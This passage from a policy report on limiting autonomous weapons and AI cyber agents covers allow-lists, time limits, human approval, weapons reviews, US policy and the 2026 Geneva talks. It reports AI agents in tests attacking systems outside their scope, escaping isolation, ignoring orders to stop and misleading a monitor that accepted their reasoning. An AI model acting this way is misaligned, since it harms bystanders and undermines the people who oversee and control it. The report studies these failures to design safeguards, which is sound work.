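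States could also try to ban these agents. Dubber and Lazar object that a ban would be hard to verify, that code leaks easily, and that defenders might become complacent. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone. But they also blame rivalry between states for rushed deployment, so an agreement that slowed the rivalry would help even if criminals ignored it.

### A list of permitted systems in place of a box

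For software, the nearest equivalent of a geofence is a list of the systems it may enter. The list has to identify each system individually, because names and neighbouring addresses are poor boundaries. Gemini and Opus 4.7 attacked real companies whose names matched or nearly matched that of a fictional one, and Anthropic's research model attacked computers that belonged to strangers but had addresses close to its target's.

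Telling the model which systems are in scope does not reliably keep it within them. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Saito and colleagues describe a similar failure in an email assistant whose user had told it to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant's software dropped that instruction when it condensed the conversation, and the assistant then began deleting messages and ignored repeated orders to stop.

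A barrier outside the model is more dependable. In a test, the best barrier is to cut the test network off from every other network. Anthropic believes that this isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, also warns that separately isolated agents could spread an attack to one another through shared channels such as email.

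An army cannot isolate a weapon that has to reach the enemy's network. It can send the weapon's traffic through a gateway that blocks every destination not on an approved list, but code running on an enemy computer may affect other computers connected to it without going through the gateway. The list also has the same weakness as a list of physical targets, because a permitted server may handle a hospital's records as well as an army's.

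Capping the number of strikes is less useful for software than for missiles. Mythos 5 published its malicious code for one fictional target, and the code ran on 15 systems that the model had not selected. A cap would have to count the systems affected, and the attacker may not know that number until afterwards.

### When does copied software expire?

A time limit on software has to stop every copy. If the agent runs only on its owner's servers, the owner can switch them off. If copies run elsewhere, each one needs its own timer. Suppose there are a thousand copies and each timer has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the highest failure rate the 1996 landmine protocol allows for mines. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy keeps running. Unlike a leftover mine, that copy could make more copies of itself, perhaps with the same broken timer.

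Built-in limits can still help prevent collateral damage. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was designed to stop spreading after a set date and to run its destructive code only where it found a particular industrial set-up. The security company Symantec found that it had infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but it left nearly all of them physically unharmed. Its narrow target profile did more to prevent damage than any limit on where it spread.

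The agent should not decide whether its time is up. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 saw the correct date on the systems it reached and took it as proof that they were staged. A time limit also has to end the mission. In the research model's run, the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours but left the agent running, so the agent searched for the target on the internet and attacked strangers.

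A working way to give up might have prevented that. When Anthropic replayed the run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its command did not work.

### Can a person approve each step?

A person can approve each step of a single agent's mission, but the work grows with the number of agents. Some of Anthropic's runs contained about 2,000 actions. At one minute per action, reviewing one such run would take about 33 hours, roughly as long as the longest run lasted. Reviewing 700 agents with that many actions each would take more than 23,000 hours.

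It would be more practical to require approval whenever an agent is about to enter a new system, or change or delete anything. The reviewer also has to ask precise questions. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes in 75 per cent of samples. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that the authorisation did not cover it.

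Reviewers should see what the agent is doing before they read its reasons, because a hurried officer could be misled in the same way as an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

Approval also affects who counts as taking part in a war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in hostilities. Saito and colleagues argue that a civilian hacker who approves each step is clearly participating directly. If the hacker only gives the system a goal and leaves, the system makes the decisions that cause the harm, and the existing legal test would tend to treat the hacker like a weapons designer, whose work does not count as direct participation. Saito and colleagues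 propose measuring how much a person decided at launch, and find that current AI governance tools do not record this. Such a record would also help investigators after any strike by a system with a broad objective.

### Protection that does not depend on the attacker

Infrastructure operators can protect civilians without knowing whether an attacker obeys any limits. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder in a water company's system cannot reach the electricity supply. They also want operators to keep manual controls and offline copies of important records. These measures are not new, but many operators have put them off because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences.

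Manual control has worked against human hackers. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within about six hours by sending staff to substations to operate the switches by hand. Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly by luck. According to Greenberg, it rebuilt its network using the only surviving copy of some essential data, which was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. A company that deliberately keeps an offline copy does not need that luck, but it has to pay for the copy and practise using it.

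Resilience also reduces what an attacker gains. If a grid can recover in six hours, a system ordered to stop supplies for two days has less reason to attack the grid's computers. It may choose a physical strike instead, and replacing a destroyed transformer takes much longer than restoring lost data from a backup. Operators therefore need spare equipment as well as spare copies of their software.

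## Which limits do states require today?

No treaty in force sets general limits on where an autonomous weapon may search, for how long, or for what targets. States must keep every attack within the law of armed conflict, and most must also review new weapons before adopting them. The United States also has its own detailed policy. In November 2026, the states that debate these weapons in Geneva gave their experts two years to draft an international text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

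### What a weapons reviewer has to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out the review itself and does not have to publish the result.

A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not one particular attack. According to the ICRC, a reviewer can do this only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. For a radar-hunting munition, the reviewer can study the receiver, the target profile and trial results.

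A system with a broad objective is much harder to review. The reviewer needs to know every kind of object the system could select, because a missile launcher and a substation raise different legal questions. The reviewer also needs evidence that the system, or its user, can forecast reverberating effects.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system breaks its limits in fewer than one mission in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a violation. For the same confidence with each of eight kinds of target, they would need about 24,000. Testers could run that many in simulation, but the reviewer would have to trust that the simulated power grid behaves like a real one.

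The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the legal review of a weapon if a modification, such as a machine-learning update, changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. But a commander may give a system its objective long after the review. An order to "disrupt enemy logistics" could add more kinds of target than any update, without changing the software. A careful reviewer would probably approve such a system only with a fixed list of targets and a maximum area, which would reduce the broad objective to an instruction to attack specified target profiles.

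### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews, among other things. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that are consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut its radio link, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

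The directive protects civilians from a weapon that strays outside its limits, but it sets no maximum area or time for those limits. If a commander intended a weapon to search a whole province for a week, a weapon that did so would comply.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. This helps limit broad objectives because an order that adds bridges to the targets of a radar-hunting weapon could take it outside its approval.

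Under Pentagon policy, semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. These weapons attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so whether a weapon needs review can depend on how broad a group may be. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the policy gives examples such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. This suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the Pentagon has not specified the limit.

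Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice of target still covers what they hit.

Little public evidence shows how strictly the Pentagon applies the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new edition for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI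 laws and policies.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the autonomous cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar, and it probably does not cover planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive's rules on testing and legal review would then apply to it, but it would still not need senior review if a person selected every target, even from a list the software had drawn up.

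### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so the Pentagon has reasons both to keep the 2023 limits and to loosen them.

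An update that could change any of the 2023 requirements was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Tan wanted the update to define target groups more precisely and specify how the policy applies to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

### What other governments accept

China has proposed a ban that would cover very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, it listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a system with a broad objective and a working off-switch would remain legal.

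Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. As with the American directive, how much the policy protects civilians depends on who sets those limits and how strict they are.

Russia maintains that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it also argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that want a binding treaty. Treaty supporters argue that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

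### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC has called for a treaty since 2021. It wants two prohibitions:

- no autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain
- no autonomous weapons that target people

All other autonomous weapons would have to comply with a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature
- **Duration and area:** a limited period and a limited geographic scope
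- **Scale:** a limited number of strikes
- **Situation:** only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off; otherwise, a mechanism that destroys or disables it

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group has been revising a fuller draft since 2024, but its 2023 report shows which limits its members had accepted by consensus. The table compares the ICRC's clauses with that report and with the American directive.

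| ICRC clause | UN expert group, 2023 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Bars only weapons that cannot comply with existing law | No ban, but requires testing and technology that staff can explain and audit |
| Ban on targeting people | None | None |
| Only targets military by nature | States should limit target types "when necessary" | No fixed types, but a substantial change needs new approval |
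| Limited duration and area | States should limit both "when necessary" | Must match the commander's intentions |
| Limited number of strikes | States should limit scale "when necessary" | No explicit cap |
| No civilians present | None | None |
| Supervision and shutdown | Control is needed, in no fixed form | Clear procedures for switching functions off, but no general duty of live supervision |

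All three texts contain limits on time and area, but only the ICRC would apply them to every autonomous weapon. Its rule on targets would also restrict a broad objective the most, because the other two texts would let a state put power stations on a weapon's target list.

The ICRC argues that states do best to ban a weapon before anyone fields it, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. It contrasts those lasers with anti-personnel mines, which some military powers will not give up before their potential adversaries do. In 2025, five states bordering Russia, including Finland and Poland, moved to leave the mine-ban treaty. The laser precedent is a poor match for autonomous weapons in general, since many are already in service, but it fits weapons that choose their own kinds of target much better, because no army is known to have fielded one.

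### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Three weeks earlier, a UN General Assembly committee had called on the convention's members to begin negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

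An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the vote overstates support for binding rules. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters during the conference. According to Jurist, the figure includes states that are only open to negotiating such rules.

The seven treaty supporters had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a compromise of 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the word "protocol" out of the mandate. According to Jurist, the expert group will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

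The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. The June memorandum suggests some of its reasons. It argues that AI can make operations more precise and that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Russia also raised procedural objections. Both countries are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but a treaty could settle two questions which that law leaves open, namely how large an area is too large and whether activating a weapon counts as the attack.

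Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result less favorably. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold writes that Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

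The mandate at least produces a text that supporters could negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could veto it. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, but the United States and Russia joined neither. An agreement on autonomous weapons would also bind only the states that consent to it, whether they negotiated it inside or outside the convention.

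### When the supplier sets the limit

A company can restrict how an army uses its AI. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

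The government then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic on the grounds that the company was a supply chain risk, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits, according to an unsigned report on Puresource News. The same report says the government later granted a waiver for one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos.

The June memorandum makes such limits much harder to impose. The White House orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, write that this rule is widely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

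The government has a strong argument against a remote off-switch, because a company or a hacker could use it during a battle. The argument is weaker against a limit agreed in the contract, because commanders know about it before they rely on the system. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails.

Still, a supplier's limit is a poor substitute for law, because the army can buy from a competitor with looser terms and the supplier may not know how the army used its model, as after the Minab strike. Anthropic's limit also did not cover decision support, such as the use of Claude within Maven during the war on Iran.

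### Who could check a limit that exists only in software?

Inspectors can count the submunitions in a cluster bomb or test the timers in a sample of mines, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone has a geofence. Its owner could also remove the geofence with a software update after an inspection. To check the software, inspectors would need access to code and target profiles that no army wants an enemy to see. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has no inspectorate.

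Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. A munition that carries only a radar receiver cannot search for bridges, and one with 45 minutes of fuel cannot search for longer than that. States could favour limits of this kind in a treaty, although a state could later fit a camera or a larger fuel tank. Hardware limits don't work for planning software, because it runs on ordinary computers.

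States could also make it harder to alter records after a strike. Before a mission, an army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its software and target list, which is a short code calculated from the files that reveals nothing useful about their contents. If a strike later killed civilians, the army could show investigators the files, and a matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered them since. Investigators would also need secure hardware that records what software the weapon ran, because the fingerprint would not prove that it ran the software in those files.

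Anyone investigating civilian harm caused by a system with a broad objective would also need the commander's order and the options the software evaluated. The Department of Defense requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, but those auditors work for the same department as the commanders. Outsiders depend on what the department chooses to release, as they still do in the Minab case.
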